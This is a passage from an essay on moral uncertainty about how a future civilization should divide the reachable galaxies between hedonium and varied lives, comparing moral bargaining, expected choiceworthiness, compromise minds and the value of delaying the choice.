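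The verdict also depends on which decisions we group together. Suppose the distant galaxies matter most under hedonism, while the Milky Way matters most under its rivals. If the builder makes one plan for both, bargaining can give hedonism the galaxies and its rivals the Milky Way. If she decides about each separately, there is nothing to trade. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds, and in 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that we should include whatever plans the person is able to decide on now. This helps in the builder's case, but a civilization able to plan further ahead would then reach a different verdict from the same credences.

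A more basic objection is that bargaining ignores what we know about the stakes. If the builder were confident that hedonism's stakes were a million times larger, or a millionth as large, the two theories would still get the same shares. It seems reasonable not to let stakes decide everything, but giving them no weight seems to repeat the mistake of telling Charlie to enter the machine.

### When dividing the galaxies is best

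Many people would expect moral uncertainty to favor dividing the resources, but maximizing expected choiceworthiness rarely does. Suppose a fraction *q* becomes hedonium and the rest supports varied lives. If all the theories are linear in resources, the total is

EC(*q*) = *q* × EC(hedonium) + (1 − *q*) × EC(varied future).

The total changes in a straight line as more galaxies are devoted to hedonium, so it is highest when either all or none of them are, unless the two futures score the same. If hedonium scores even slightly higher, each extra galaxy devoted to it raises the total. A risk-neutral builder, who cares only about the average result and not how much results vary, therefore has no reason to stop before the last galaxy.

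Hedging against moral mistakes through variety has the same problem as mixing several kinds of hardware. If ten uses of resources each have a 10 percent chance of being the only valuable one, dividing the galaxies equally among them guarantees a tenth of the possible value. But if one use has an 11 percent chance, a risk-neutral builder should put everything into it.

The result changes if resources have diminishing returns under some theories. Suppose that, under the other views, the value of varied lives is proportional to the square root of the resources devoted to them, so a quarter of the resources achieves half of the value. The other numbers are the same as in the break-even example.

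| *K* | Best share for varied lives | Score of that plan | All hedonium | All varied lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 43% | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 11% | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.4% | 3.02 | 3.01 | 0.42 |

Once *K* is above about 6, dividing the galaxies is better than either pure plan. Even when *K* is 100, the varied future keeps about 90 million galaxies, because on the other views the first few are worth far more than the rest. A hedonist who isn't certain of hedonism therefore has a reason to spare the Milky Way even if no one could stop her from using it.

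Building one thing that does fairly well on every theory can be better than dividing resources among the theories. In *Moral Uncertainty*, Rebecca is equally unsure whether pleasure or self-realization makes a life good. She can have a life of pure pleasure, a life of secluded study, or a life with nearly as much pleasure as the first and nearly as much self-realization as the second. She should obviously take the third. For the universe, the equivalent might be the blissful and wise minds that hedonists could accept in a trade. Suppose these minds score 0.7 on hedonism and 0.7 on the other views, while hedonium scores 1 on hedonism and 0 on the others, and the varied future scores 0 on hedonism and 1 on the others. With a credence of 0.2 in hedonism, the blissful and wise minds have the highest expected choiceworthiness whenever *K* is between about 1.7 and 9.3, even if every theory is linear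 in resources. As with trade, the compromise fails if such minds produce far less pleasure than hedonium does.

The builder could also delay the choice. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) recommends aiming for "viatopia", a society that hasn't settled on an ideal future but can guide itself toward one, with many moral views flourishing and many futures still open. In the break-even example, learning whether hedonism is true before building anything would be worth about 0.03*K* + 0.4, since she would build hedonium if it were true and the varied future if it weren't. When *K* is 13, that is 0.79, compared with 0.40 for committing now to either future. Waiting would be worthwhile even if it meant losing nearly half of the reachable resources, provided that she did learn which theory was true.
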